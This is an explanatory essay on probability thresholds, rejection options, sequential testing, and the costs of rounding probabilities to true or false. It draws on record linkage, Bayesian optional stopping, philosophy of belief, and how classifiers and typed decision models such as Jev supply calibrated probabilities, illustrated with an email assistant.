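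According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and declined cases when the posterior probabilities contain errors. If a model is overconfident about billing and underconfident about sales, one threshold will be too low for billing and too high for sales. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results with these on satellite and aerial images. The single threshold is still the usual starting point. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) traces the practice of abstaining at low confidence to Chow. It studies typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the calling program supplies.

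### Links, non-links and clerical review

Statisticians who merged large files had the same three choices but set their thresholds differently. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage*, from 1969, deals with two files that may contain records of the same people but share no reliable identification number. The program classifies each pair of records as a link, a non-link or a "possible link", which a clerk then examines.

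The program notes which details agree, such as the name, date of birth and address. It then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this pattern is when two records belong to the same person than when they don't. Agreement on a rare surname is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. Fellegi and Sunter's formulas give a ratio of about 100 for agreement on a surname that one person in 100 has, and about 10,000 for one that one person in 10,000 has. If errors in names are independent of errors in addresses, the program can multiply the ratios for name and address.

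The designer decides in advance what share of unmatched pairs the program may link and what share of matched pairs it may declare non-links. The program sorts the patterns by their ratios, links pairs from the top until it reaches the limit for false links, and declares non-links from the bottom until it reaches the other limit. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for the clerks. The following figures are invented.

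| What agrees | Share of matched pairs | Share of unmatched pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date and address | 80% | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| Name and birth date | 12% | 0.04% | 300 |
| Name only | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Birth date only | 2% | 3% | 0.67 |
| Nothing | 1% | 95.95% | 0.01 |

If the designer allows the program to link 0.05% of unmatched pairs and miss 1% of matched ones, the program links the top two patterns, declares the bottom one a non-link and sends the other two to the clerks. With limits of 1.05% and 3%, it can decide every pair without the clerks.

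*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow's rule minimizes the expected cost. Fellegi and Sunter's rule starts from error rates and minimizes the number of undecided cases, without using the prior probability of a match. Suppose the two files yield a million pairs, of which 1,000 are matched. The program in the table correctly links 920 of these, but it also links 0.05% of the 999,000 unmatched pairs, or about 500. More than a third of its links are wrong, even though it stays within its error-rate limit. A pair that agrees on name and birth date has only a 23% chance of being a match. Chow's rule would never link such a pair, whatever the costs of errors and reviews, because "no match" is more probable. It would either declare a non-link or send the pair to a clerk.

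Fellegi and Sunter noted that their result would change if the aim were instead to minimize the overall probability of error or some general loss. They suggested choosing the two error rates with such losses in mind.

Tepping's 1968 *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* had already based the decision on expected cost. Tepping worked on magazine publishers' subscription lists, where the program had to decide whether a new order came from an existing subscriber. The model has five actions instead of three, because the publisher can act provisionally while it looks for more information. One publisher's staff estimated the costs.

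| Action | Cost if the records match | Cost if they do not | Best when the probability of a match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | $0.00 | $6.01 | above 92% |
| Link for now and investigate | $0.41 | $1.13 | 64% to 92% |
| Wait and investigate | $0.77 | $0.77 | never |
| Treat as different for now and investigate | $0.82 | $0.41 | 19% to 64% |
| Treat as different | $2.59 | $0.00 | below 19% |

Waiting without acting is never the best choice here, because one of the other actions has a lower expected loss at every probability. The email assistant can similarly add a tentative entry to the user's own calendar and ask before sending any invitations.

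Tepping applied the model to about 10,000 orders, which gave about 192,000 pairs of records. The publisher's existing rule, based on intuition, would have cost about $1,800 for this sample, and the new rule about $950. The saving is probably somewhat overstated, since Tepping used the same sample to choose the best action for each class of pairs and to estimate the cost. The costs were also tentative, and there was no definitive check on the staff's judgments of which records matched.

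The model also shows when more detail is worth having. Tepping considers splitting a class of pairs into two, for example by also comparing house numbers. The split reduces the expected cost if either part has a different best action from the whole class, and otherwise saves nothing. In practice, people often set the limits by judgement. Resnick (2017) describes an upper cut-off above which pairs are "almost certainly" matches and a lower one below which they almost certainly are not, and admits that the phrase is indefinite. Resnick also questions clerical review that brings no new data about a pair. A clerk who sees only the fields the program has already compared may still interpret them better, but somebody should check this before paying for the review.

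### Waiting for more evidence

The assistant can also wait for the next message in the conversation. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out during the Second World War when to stop collecting evidence. His sequential test compares two hypotheses, here that the user wants an appointment and that the user does not. It multiplies the current likelihood ratio by the ratio for each new piece of evidence, and stops when the product reaches an upper or lower bound.

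For error rates of about 5% on both sides, the bounds are 19 and 1/19. The upper bound works because any series of messages that takes the ratio to 19 is at least 19 times as probable if the user wants an appointment as if the user does not. If the user wants one, these series have a total probability of about 95%, since the test misses the other 5%. If the user does not want one, their total probability is therefore at most 95%/19, or 5%. The same argument in reverse gives the lower bound.

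Suppose that a conversation goes like this:

| Message | Its likelihood ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| "We should talk about the budget." | 3 | 3 |
| "Maybe email is enough." | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| "On second thoughts, Thursday would suit me." | 5 | 7.5 |
| "Shall we say two o'clock?" | 4 | 30 |

After the fourth message the product is above 19, so the test stops and concludes that the user wants an appointment. The product often overshoots a bound, as it does here, so the test's real error rates tend to be lower than planned. The inequalities in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, imply that the two rates never add up to more than 10% with these bounds.

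The test needs less evidence on average because it stops early in clear cases. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Suppose that every signal has a ratio of either 2 or 1/2. A test with a fixed number of signals then needs 23 to keep both error rates below 5%. A sequential test stops when the signals for one side outnumber those for the other by five, which takes 14 signals on average and gives error rates of 3%. A single run can take many more than 14 signals, so a program also needs a rule for giving up.

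Wald's bounds, like those of Fellegi and Sunter, apply to the likelihood ratio and leave out the prior. If the user makes an appointment after one conversation in ten, a ratio of 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 9, a probability of 68%. That is too low to send invitations, even if the assistant has no way to ask. To reach 90% from this prior, the assistant needs a ratio of 81.

To decide whether waiting is worthwhile, a designer needs to know how much harm the delay does. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* assigns a loss to each kind of error and a fixed penalty to each postponement, which makes waiting much like asking a question. For the assistant, the penalty may be the risk that somebody else takes the Thursday slot. According to the MIT notes, the test should not begin if the penalty for one observation exceeds the loss from the worst possible error. When the program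 decides whether to wait again, it should ignore what it has already lost by waiting, because it can't recover that loss.

Suppose the assistant's probability is 75% and the next message will either triple the odds or divide them by three, taking the probability to 90% (with a chance of 62.5%) or 50% (with a chance of 37.5%). If the assistant can't ask, it will act at 90%, with an expected loss of 1 minute, and do nothing at 50%, with an expected loss of 2 minutes. The average is about 1.4 minutes, compared with 2.5 for acting at once, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself loses less than 1.1 minutes. If the assistant can ask, at a loss of 1 minute, it should ask now. Waiting gains nothing, because at 50% it would ask anyway, and at 90% asking and acting have the same expected loss.

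### Stopping when the probability is high enough

An assistant that waits until its probability reaches 90% stops when the evidence looks best, which may seem to bias its decision. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it makes some methods unreliable. For example, companies compare two versions of a web page by showing them to different visitors, and often judge the result by a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the versions were equally good. If they check the p-value repeatedly and stop as soon as it falls below 5%, their false positive rate, which is how often they find a difference when none exists, will be far above 5%. Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, cite simulations in which this rate was typically above 50%.

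Posterior probabilities don't have this problem if the prior and the model are right. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) defines the requirement in terms of odds. Among cases with stated odds of 3 to 1, for example, the claim should be true three times as often as it is false. Deng and colleagues prove that this still holds when a program's stopping point isn't fixed in advance, provided that the program uses all the data collected so far and bases the decision to stop only on those data. So a company that declares a difference real once the odds reach 9 to 1 will be wrong in at most 10% of those declarations.

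Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 conversations, the user wants an appointment in half of them, and each message either triples the odds of that or divides them by three. The assistant reads until the probability that the user wants an appointment reaches 90% or 10%. Of the 500 conversations that call for an appointment, 450 reach 90% and 50 reach 10%. Of the other 500, 50 reach 90%. The assistant therefore stops at 90% in 500 conversations and is right in 450 of them, so the 90% figure is accurate. It remains accurate even if the assistant never stops at 10% and always waits for 90%. All 500 conversations that call for an appointment then eventually reach 90%, along with one in nine of the others, or about 56, and 500 out of 556 is again about 90%.

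Suppose the assistant assumes even prior odds, but users want an appointment in only 100 of the 1,000 conversations. If it stops when its posterior probability reaches 90% or 10%, it reaches 90% in 90 of those 100 conversations and in 90 of the other 900. Users want an appointment in only half of those 180 conversations. The cause is the assumed prior rather than the stopping rule, since two favourable messages in a row would be just as misleading if the assistant always read exactly two.

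However, a bad model can do more damage when the assistant keeps reading until it reaches a threshold. Suppose the prior odds really are even, but the messages reveal nothing about what the user wants and each is equally likely to raise or lower the assistant's odds. If the assistant reads two messages, it reaches 90% in a quarter of conversations. If it keeps reading until it reaches 90%, it will eventually do so in all of them, and half of its appointments will be unwanted. A less extreme fault is easy to overlook in email, where replies often quote the previous message. An assistant that counts the quotation as new evidence may multiply the odds by 3 twice and report 90% when the evidence supports only 75%.

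The hypothesis that a new web page is better does not specify how much better, so the analyst also needs a prior for the size of the difference. Researchers often use a standard one for convenience. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) examines the consequences, starting from simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. He stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations, and the stated odds matched the real ones. But he had drawn the simulated effects from the same prior that he used in the analysis.

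Nobody knows whether real effects follow a standard prior, and some standard priors can't generate simulated data because their probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1. So de Heide and Grünwald used a stricter check. They tested whether the odds remain accurate for particular values of the unknown quantities. Most standard priors failed this check with optional stopping. The two researchers conclude that only people whose prior adequately represents their beliefs about every unknown quantity can say that optional stopping is no problem for them.

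Deng's group, which worked at Microsoft, prefers to estimate the prior from a company's earlier experiments, assuming that the new one resembles them. The email assistant can do the same with the user's past conversations. Its designers should also check its probabilities at the moments when it stopped reading and acted, because these could be too high even if a check on all messages shows good results.

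## What is lost when a program rounds a probability to true or false

Most programming languages have a built-in type for true and false, but none for "75% likely". Programmers therefore tend to round a probability as soon as a model returns it and write every later step as if the claim were certain. This keeps the code short, but the later steps make mistakes that keeping the probability would have prevented.

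### Errors build up across steps

The assistant's invitation for the Thursday message is correct only if the user wants an appointment, "Thursday" means this week, and the sender wants a phone call rather than a visit. Suppose the assistant gives each claim a probability of 90%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. A program that rounds each probability to "true" treats the whole invitation as correct. With seven such claims, the chance falls to 48%, so the invitation probably contains a mistake, but the program still treats it as correct.

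If the claims are not independent, the probability that all three are true can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if no message ever leads to more than one error, and 90% if the errors always occur together, for example because forwarded messages cause the assistant to get all three claims wrong. The designers can't work out the probability from the separate ones, so they have to count how often all three claims are true together.

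### One "true" for several actions

Suppose the message also asks the user to book a meeting room, which requires a €50 deposit, and the assistant is 75% sure that the user wants the room. It can show a "Book room" button or pay the deposit immediately. An unwanted button wastes two seconds and a useful one saves a minute, so the threshold for showing it is 2/62, or about 3%. Paying for an unwanted room loses €50, while not paying for a wanted one leaves the user a small chore, equivalent to losing perhaps €5. The threshold for paying is therefore 50/55, or about 91%. At 75%, the assistant should show the button but not pay the deposit.

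A program that rounds at 50% keeps only the value "true", so it pays. Paying loses €12.50 on average, while not paying loses €3.75. Rounding at 91% would protect the deposit but hide the button in every case between 3% and 91%. No single cut-off suits both actions, just as no single verdict on Jeffrey's vaccine suited both the vet and the doctor.

### Evidence that arrives later

A 75% probability that the user wants an appointment means odds of 3 to 1. Suppose the sender then writes, "No need to talk, Anna has answered my question", and such a message is 12 times as likely when the user does not want an appointment. The odds fall to 3/12, or 1 to 4, and the probability to 20%. If the program stored only "true", it has no odds to update. If later steps read "true" as 100%, the odds are infinite, and no amount of evidence can reduce them.

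Letting each new message overwrite the stored value causes the opposite problem. A message that is only twice as likely when the user does not want an appointment as when they do should reduce the odds from 3:1 to 1.5:1, leaving a 60% probability that they want one. A program that uses only this message would change "true" to "false".

Rounding also wastes weak evidence. In the original example, the prior odds were 1 to 9 and the wording had a likelihood ratio of 27. Suppose the evidence arrives instead as three independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Together they give the same 75% probability, but each clue alone gives only 25%. A program that rounds after every clue and then starts again from the prior will store "false" three times.

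### Keeping the probability in code

The simplest remedy is to store the probability and compare it with a threshold only where the program acts:

```
odds = 3.0                                   # after the first message
odds = odds * likelihood_ratio(next_message)
p = odds / (1 + odds)

if p > 0.03: show_room_button()
if p > 0.91: pay_deposit()
```

The program should also record which messages the odds already include, so that it doesn't count a quoted message twice.

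Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2014), in *Uncertain〈T〉*, built a similar remedy into the programming language. T stands for an ordinary type, such as a number, and a variable of the new type holds a probability distribution, which gives the values the number might have and how probable each one is. Their main example is GPS. Phones report a position and an error radius, but of the 100 most popular Windows Phone applications, 22 used GPS and only one, Pizza Hut's, took the radius into account.

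The researchers recorded a walk and calculated the speed every second from successive positions. The average was a plausible 3.5 mph, but the calculated speed was above 7 mph for 35 seconds and once reached 59 mph. Even with the best accuracy phones offered, the 95% error radius was 4 metres. If the errors in two positions are independent, they combine to about 4 × √2 = 5.7 metres. Over one second, that produces a speed error of 12.7 mph, about four times walking speed.

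With the new type, the programmer still writes `Speed = Distance / dt`, but the program records the formula as a graph instead of calculating a number. When it reaches a condition such as `if (Speed > 4)`, it repeatedly draws possible positions from the GPS error distribution, puts them through the formula, and estimates how often the condition holds. By default it follows the branch if the probability is above 50%. The programmer can raise the threshold to 90% by writing `(Speed < 4).Pr(0.9)`. In a fitness application that encourages people to walk faster than 4 mph, Bornholt and colleagues used the default for praise and 90% for telling the user to speed up. When the probability that the user is walking slower than 4 mph is between 50% and 90%, the application shows nothing.

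The number of draws depends on how close the decision is. The program draws ten at a time and uses Wald's sequential test to decide when to stop, up to a fixed maximum. Sometimes it reaches the maximum without a clear answer, and then neither `A < B` nor `A >= B` passes. Programmers need to plan for this case, perhaps by asking the user.

On the recorded walk, an ordinary condition reported running speed for 30 seconds, while the 50% test reported it for only 4. If speeding tickets relied on GPS accurate to 4 metres, an ordinary test of `Speed > 60` would give a driver at 57 mph a 32% chance of a ticket. In another example, a neural network that found edges in images had an average error of only 3.4%, but 36% of the edges it reported were false, because even a small error can push a value over the cut-off. Requiring a probability of 80% reduced the false share to 1%, but the program then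 found only 71% of the real edges instead of all of them.

The type needs someone who knows the sensor to supply a good error distribution. It also assumes that separate inputs are independent unless an expert specifies otherwise. GPS errors one second apart are often similar, so this assumption may exaggerate the error in the calculated speed. The graph does link repeated uses of the same uncertain value in a formula to one source, a connection that programmers can easily forget when they multiply bare probabilities. The idea is still in use. NSHipster, a site for Apple programmers, describes a Swift version that may need a dozen draws for a simple comparison and more than 100 for a compound one.

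### Passing distributions down a pipeline

Language software often works in stages. One stage finds names, another works out the grammar, and a later one uses both to answer a question. Each stage usually passes on only its best answer, so a mistake at the start affects everything that follows. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) treated the whole pipeline as one probabilistic model. Each stage draws an answer at random, in proportion to its probability, and passes it to the next stage. After many runs, the program chooses the final answer that came up most often. This improved results both in working out who did what to whom in a sentence and in deciding whether one text implies another.

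In the email example, suppose a message reads, "Could we do the Paris call on Thursday?" The stage that finds names gives a 60% chance that Paris is a colleague and a 40% chance that it is the Paris office. The probability that the user wants an appointment is 65% if Paris is the colleague and 95% if it is the office. If the stage passes on only the more likely answer, the program uses 65%, which is below the 71% threshold for sending invitations. Using both answers gives 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 95% = 77%, which is above the threshold.

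However, sampling requires the program to run the later stages many times. With only two possible answers, as here, the program can calculate the average directly. Sampling is more useful for tasks like parsing, where a long sentence may have thousands of possible structures.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Keeping the probabilities is useful only if they are consistent with each other. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, and so should the probabilities of a set of options when exactly one of them is true. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether this holds for Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels. For example, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked Jev whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether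 one of the other two did. They also asked Jev once per text to choose among the three. The test doesn't require knowing the correct labels, because it only compares Jev's probabilities with each other.

The sum of the probabilities of a label and its negation differed from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average. Random variation between identical requests would account for only about 1.3 points. When the researchers asked about the three labels separately, the probabilities added up to 114% on average, and to more than 100% for 159 of the 160 texts. The probability of a label also differed by about 9 points between the yes/no question and the choice question. Dividing the three yes/no probabilities by their total did not reduce this gap, so a program can't fix the numbers just by rescaling them.

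Jev still did better than Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. Qwen's probabilities for a label and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by 29 points when the researchers took the probabilities from the first word of its answer, and by 12 when they asked it to write down a probability. With the first method, Qwen gave both the label and its negation less than 50% in 196 of 480 pairs.

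Jev's answers were least consistent in the middle of the probability scale, which matters for thresholds set there. The average miss was 14 points when its probability for a label was between about 30% and 70%, but only 2 points when it was below 10% or above 90%. If a model gives 65% to "the user wants an appointment" and 45% to "the user does not want an appointment", the second answer implies only 55% for the first claim. With a threshold of 60%, whether the assistant acts then depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different question forms in one rule. For options that exclude each other, a choice question is safer because its probabilities always add up to 100%. The researchers used only one wording for negation, so some of the inconsistency may come from sensitivity to wording in general, but that would cause the same problem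 for a program that combines the numbers.

Other models have this weakness too. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) ran 12,000 consistency tests on each of 21 openly released typed decision models, allowing a deviation of 5 points. Overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100, and no model scored above 32.5 on negation. A dummy model that ignores the input and gives every option the same probability scored 89.4, but its accuracy was 39.8%. Probabilities must be consistent to be combined, but consistency doesn't make them informative.

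Economists can express inconsistency as an amount of money. Someone who treats Jev's average probabilities as fair prices would pay €1.14 for three bets, exactly one of which pays €1, and would lose 14 cents whatever happened. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against language models' forecasts of stock returns. They found substantial inconsistency, which irrelevant details in the question could make ten times as large.

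### Belief as high probability

Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary belief is a kind of rounding. On the threshold view, which Huang describes in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations* (2022), a person believes a claim outright when its probability is above some threshold, usually between 50% and 100%. The original version of this view is often called the "Lockean thesis", after John Locke.

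The best-known difficulty with rounding probabilities is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961. Suppose the threshold is 99%, and exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so a person who believes whatever passes the threshold believes of every ticket that it will lose. They also believe that one ticket will win, and these beliefs can't all be true. A bank would have the same problem if it knew that exactly one of 1,000 payments was fraudulent and rounded each one to "legitimate".

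In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but admits in the preface that the book must contain errors. If the book contains 300 independent claims, each 99% probable, the chance that all are true is about 5%. One answer to the lottery paradox is that long odds alone don't justify believing a ticket will lose. That answer works less well for the book, because the author has good evidence for every statement.

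Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up the principle that someone who believes two claims should also believe that both are true. This avoids the contradiction, but beliefs then can't safely serve as premises in a long argument, which is how programs use stored values of "true". Raising the threshold to 100% would solve both paradoxes but leave people with hardly any beliefs. A program that keeps the probabilities faces neither paradox, because it can consistently record that each ticket has a 0.1% chance of winning, that these chances add up to 100%, and that the book probably has about three errors.

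### High probability about one person

Even a correct probability sometimes seems an inadequate reason to act against somebody. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, so any given spectator is 50.1% likely not to have paid. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more probable than not, but it seems wrong for the organizers to win a case against a spectator on this basis alone. A higher threshold doesn't remove the difficulty, because such a case would still seem unfair to many people if 999 of the 1,000 hadn't paid.

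Buchak (2014), in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, makes a similar point about blame. A phone disappears from a room with only a man and a woman in it, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The man is probably the thief, but blaming him on these grounds would be wrong. Buchak concludes that blame requires belief, and that a high probability from statistics alone does not justify belief.

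One explanation is that evidence about a person should depend on what that person did. If a spectator had paid, a reliable witness would probably not have reported seeing him climb the fence, but the statistics would have been almost the same. One objection is that a witness may be right only 90% of the time, so a court that accepts witnesses but rejects statistics that make guilt 99% likely will punish more innocent people. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) emphasizes incentives instead. If courts convict people because of their group's statistics, an individual has little to gain by obeying the law.

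Suppose a payment service calculates that a new account is 95% likely to be fraudulent. The evidence may be suspicious payments from the account, or only that it belongs to a network where 95% of accounts are fraudulent. A program that stores only the probability can't treat these cases differently. If the service wants to refuse customers only for something they did, it has to store the kind of evidence as well. Philosophers still disagree about whether group statistics alone can justify a refusal, but using them seems much less objectionable when the result is an extra security check.

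### The case for rounding

Keeping every probability can take a lot of memory and computation. A complete description of how 30 yes/no claims depend on each other needs a probability for each of their 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion numbers. Practical programs avoid this by assuming many claims are independent. People have much less capacity for such calculations than computers do. Richard Holton, whom Huang quotes, argues that anyone who tried to reason with probabilities throughout would risk being overwhelmed. A settled belief also lets people stop investigating and start acting.

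Some philosophers let the threshold depend on the stakes. In Huang's example, a person in Toronto believes that the first metro leaves at six. The night before an early flight, the same person checks the timetable, although nothing has made the belief less probable. Julia Staffel objects that switching back and forth between probabilities and plain beliefs may take as much calculation as using plain beliefs saves.

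Huang compared several such rules in a computer simulation. Each simulated doctor has to find out which of 5 to 15 diseases a patient has, while the patient's risk of death rises over 100 time steps. At each step, the doctor receives a new test result and updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. The doctor gives the treatment for a disease as soon as its probability reaches the threshold. The right treatment lowers the risk of death and the wrong one raises it. Each case involves one to five patients with the same disease, and the score is the expected number of survivors. Huang ran the simulation 3,000 times for each rule at each number of diseases.

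| Diseases the doctor considers | Probability needed for treatment |
|---|---|
| All | 90% |
| All | about 85% to 95%, higher with more patients |
| The 4 most probable | 90% |
| The 2 to 6 most probable, more with more patients | 90% |
| The 2 to 6 most probable, more with more patients | 100% |

The rule that required certainty did worst in every condition, and doctors using it never reached a decision in 75% of cases. The other four rules had similar average scores but did well in different conditions. Whether doctors considered every possible disease made little difference when there were few, but when there were many, doctors who considered only a few did better because they decided much sooner. If the leading disease has a probability of 60% and the four most probable diseases have 80% between them, ignoring the rest raises the leading disease to 75%. The risk is that the patient has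 one of the diseases the doctor ignored.

Doctors who considered every disease and raised their threshold for larger groups of patients did badly in difficult cases, because they often ran out of time. They also had no good reason to raise it. Extra patients multiply all the benefits and harms by the same number, and by Elkan's argument this leaves the best threshold unchanged.

Huang concludes that no simple threshold rule works well in all conditions, and that a rule flexible enough to do so would no longer make reasoning simpler. But the simulation doesn't show how much effort rounding saves. All the doctors worked with probabilities until treatment, their calculations took no effort, and none decided by comparing expected costs.

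### What a remembered belief is worth

A program that has stored only "true" may later need a probability. Pruss (2022), in *It can be rational to act as if one's beliefs were more*, considers a similar case, in which a person stores a belief whenever its probability is at least 95% and then forgets the number. An estimate of 95% for the stored belief would be too low, because some of the stored beliefs had probabilities of 97% or 99.9%. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 95% and 100%, their average would be 97.5%. Pruss expects fewer beliefs at the higher probabilities, which would put the average between 95% and 97.5%.

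One objection is that people make mistakes, so some stored beliefs never deserved 95%. Pruss replies that overestimates and underestimates can be ignored unless one kind is known to be more common. But they may not cancel out. If far more claims deserve 90% than 99%, more will be overestimated past the threshold than underestimated below it, and the average could then be below 95%. A software team can check some of its stored values. If 188 of 200 values of "true" turn out to be correct, 94% is a reasonable figure for others of the same kind.

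### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another argument for rounding concerns very small probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses a stranger who asks for a wallet containing $1 and promises to pay back $1 billion tomorrow. If the stranger has more than a one in a billion chance of being honest, handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. Most people think handing it over would be foolish, and rounding such probabilities down to zero avoids doing so.

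The philosopher Richard Chappell gives a case where rounding small probabilities to zero is disastrous. An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and a billion people can each launch a missile that has a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody launches, even though launching all the missiles would give about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Rounding to zero also removes any reason to prefer a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance to one with half that chance, even if both are free.

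Rethink Priorities finds rounding easier to defend when the tiny probability expresses vague doubts about how the world works, as with the stranger, than when it is a known chance, as with the missiles. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the stranger's chance is one in a billion or one in ten billion. Software failures often resemble the missiles. If a service handles a billion messages a day, a fault that affects one message in 100 million will occur about ten times a day. Its designers should therefore work out the total harm across all messages before ignoring the fault.

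### When rounding is harmless

Rounding loses nothing if the program rounds only when it acts, uses the right threshold for that action, and no later step uses the rounded value. Every probability on the same side of the threshold would have led to the same choice.

Rounding earlier is also safe if it could not change any later decision. Suppose a claim is 99.9% probable. Evidence that is 12 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true would lower that probability only to 98.8%. Ten independent claims, each 99.9% probable, are all true with a probability of 99%. Both figures are well above the 91% needed to pay the room deposit. With 100 such claims, the probability that all are true falls to just over 90%, so the assistant should not pay.

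Rounding to two decimal places usually does little harm, because it changes a probability by at most half a percentage point. In the example where a wrong invitation loses ten minutes and a missed one loses four, rounding adds at most 14 × 0.005 minutes, or about four seconds, to the average loss. Two decimals are less adequate near certainty, where 99% can stand for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, or odds from 66 to 199 to 1. Jev returns two decimals, and none of its 4,320 yes/no answers in the consistency test was below 1% or above 99%. With answers like these, an action that needs 99.9% would never take place.

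## How a model supplies a probability for each answer

In the email example, the 75% came from counting messages with similar wording. Most programs get the number from a model instead. They may convert a classifier's score to a probability, read a language model's probabilities for the possible answers, prompt the model to output a confidence level, or call a typed decision model. Code can compare the resulting number with a threshold, but none of these methods guarantees that it is accurate.

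### Classifier scores

A classifier is a model trained to sort inputs into classes. It first computes a score for each class, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If "appointment" scores 1.1 and "no appointment" scores 0, the results are about 3 and 1, so the probabilities are about 75% and 25%.

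According to Brom and Weigang, typed decision models use the same formula but first divide every score by a number called the temperature. In the example, a temperature of 2 lowers the 75% to 63%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 90%. The more probable answer stays the same, but an assistant that sends invitations above 71% would send them only at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, not at 2. Someone therefore has to check the temperature against real cases.

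### Reading or asking a language model

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) uses these probabilities to make an ordinary language model choose from a list. The prompt contains the case and the numbered options, and the reply begins with "Best answer: [". The program then reads the model's probability for each continuation, such as "1]" or "2]". Suppose these two have 54% and 18%, and the other 28% belongs to text that is not a valid answer. Dividing each by their total of 72% gives 75% and 25%. The closing bracket distinguishes option 1 from the start of option 12. Systems that label options with single letters can't handle more than 26.

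Language models also assign more probability to options in some list positions than in others. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a correction that moves each option through every position and averages the results. The most probable first token may also differ from the answer the model would give in a full reply.

A program can also ask the model to write down how confident it is. This works even if the model's provider hides the token probabilities. The stated number is only generated text, but in the consistency test in the previous section, Qwen's stated probabilities contradicted each other less than its token probabilities did. The program can also ask the same question 20 times and count how often each answer appears, which takes 20 times the computation.

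### Typed decision models and Jev

A typed decision model takes a state and one or more questions. The state is the material to judge, such as an email or a customer record, and each question has its own options. For each question, the model returns a probability distribution over exactly those options. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) notes that the calling program can supply new options with every request, whereas a conventional classifier has a fixed set. The model answers each question without seeing its answers to the others.

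TypeSafe released the best-known such model, Jev, in September 2026. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. A Choice picks one option from a list, a Score rates the state on an ordered scale, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows Jev's answers about a customer whose payouts keep failing and who must pay two contractors by Friday.

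| Question | Type | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four teams should handle this? | Choice | Billing, 97% |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | 89% |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Score | "Frustrated" 66%, average level 2.34 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | 7% |

The four levels of frustration run from 0 ("Calm") to 3 ("Angry"), and the score of 2.34 is their probability-weighted average. With 66% on "Frustrated", which is level 2, the remaining 34% must be almost entirely on "Angry", since 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34. A program that alerts a manager about angry customers should use the 34% rather than the score, because an average can hide a high probability of anger. For example, a customer who is equally likely to be calm or angry has an average of 1.5, between "Mildly annoyed" and "Frustrated".

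A Choice also returns a "confidence", which is easy to mistake for a probability. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula, where m is the highest probability and K is the number of options:

confidence = (m − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Confidence is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. A probability of 75% becomes a confidence of 50% with two options and 67% with four. According to *ThinkJev*, TypeSafe recommends basing actions on this confidence, but a threshold calculated from costs applies to the probability. If a designer compares the 71% threshold for invitations with the confidence in a two-option Choice, the assistant will act only when the probability is above 85.5%. The confidence for a Score follows a different formula. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains that probability on a neighbouring level lowers this confidence less than the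 same probability on a distant level.

TypeSafe AI advises programmers to split a complicated judgement into simple questions and combine the answers in code. Jev answers each question in isolation, so its answers don't show how the claims depend on each other. A separate question about all the claims together may help.

Diogo Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev has a new architecture and that its training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, aims to produce "epistemically honest probabilities". He also says that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true only in that Jev can't return an answer outside the list, but it can still pick a wrong one.

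TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or training reward. At launch, it compared Jev with the average answer of two leading language models on its own tasks and gave no results on public benchmarks. In October, the clinical trial researchers still had no access to the architecture or training procedure of the next version, Jev 1.14.

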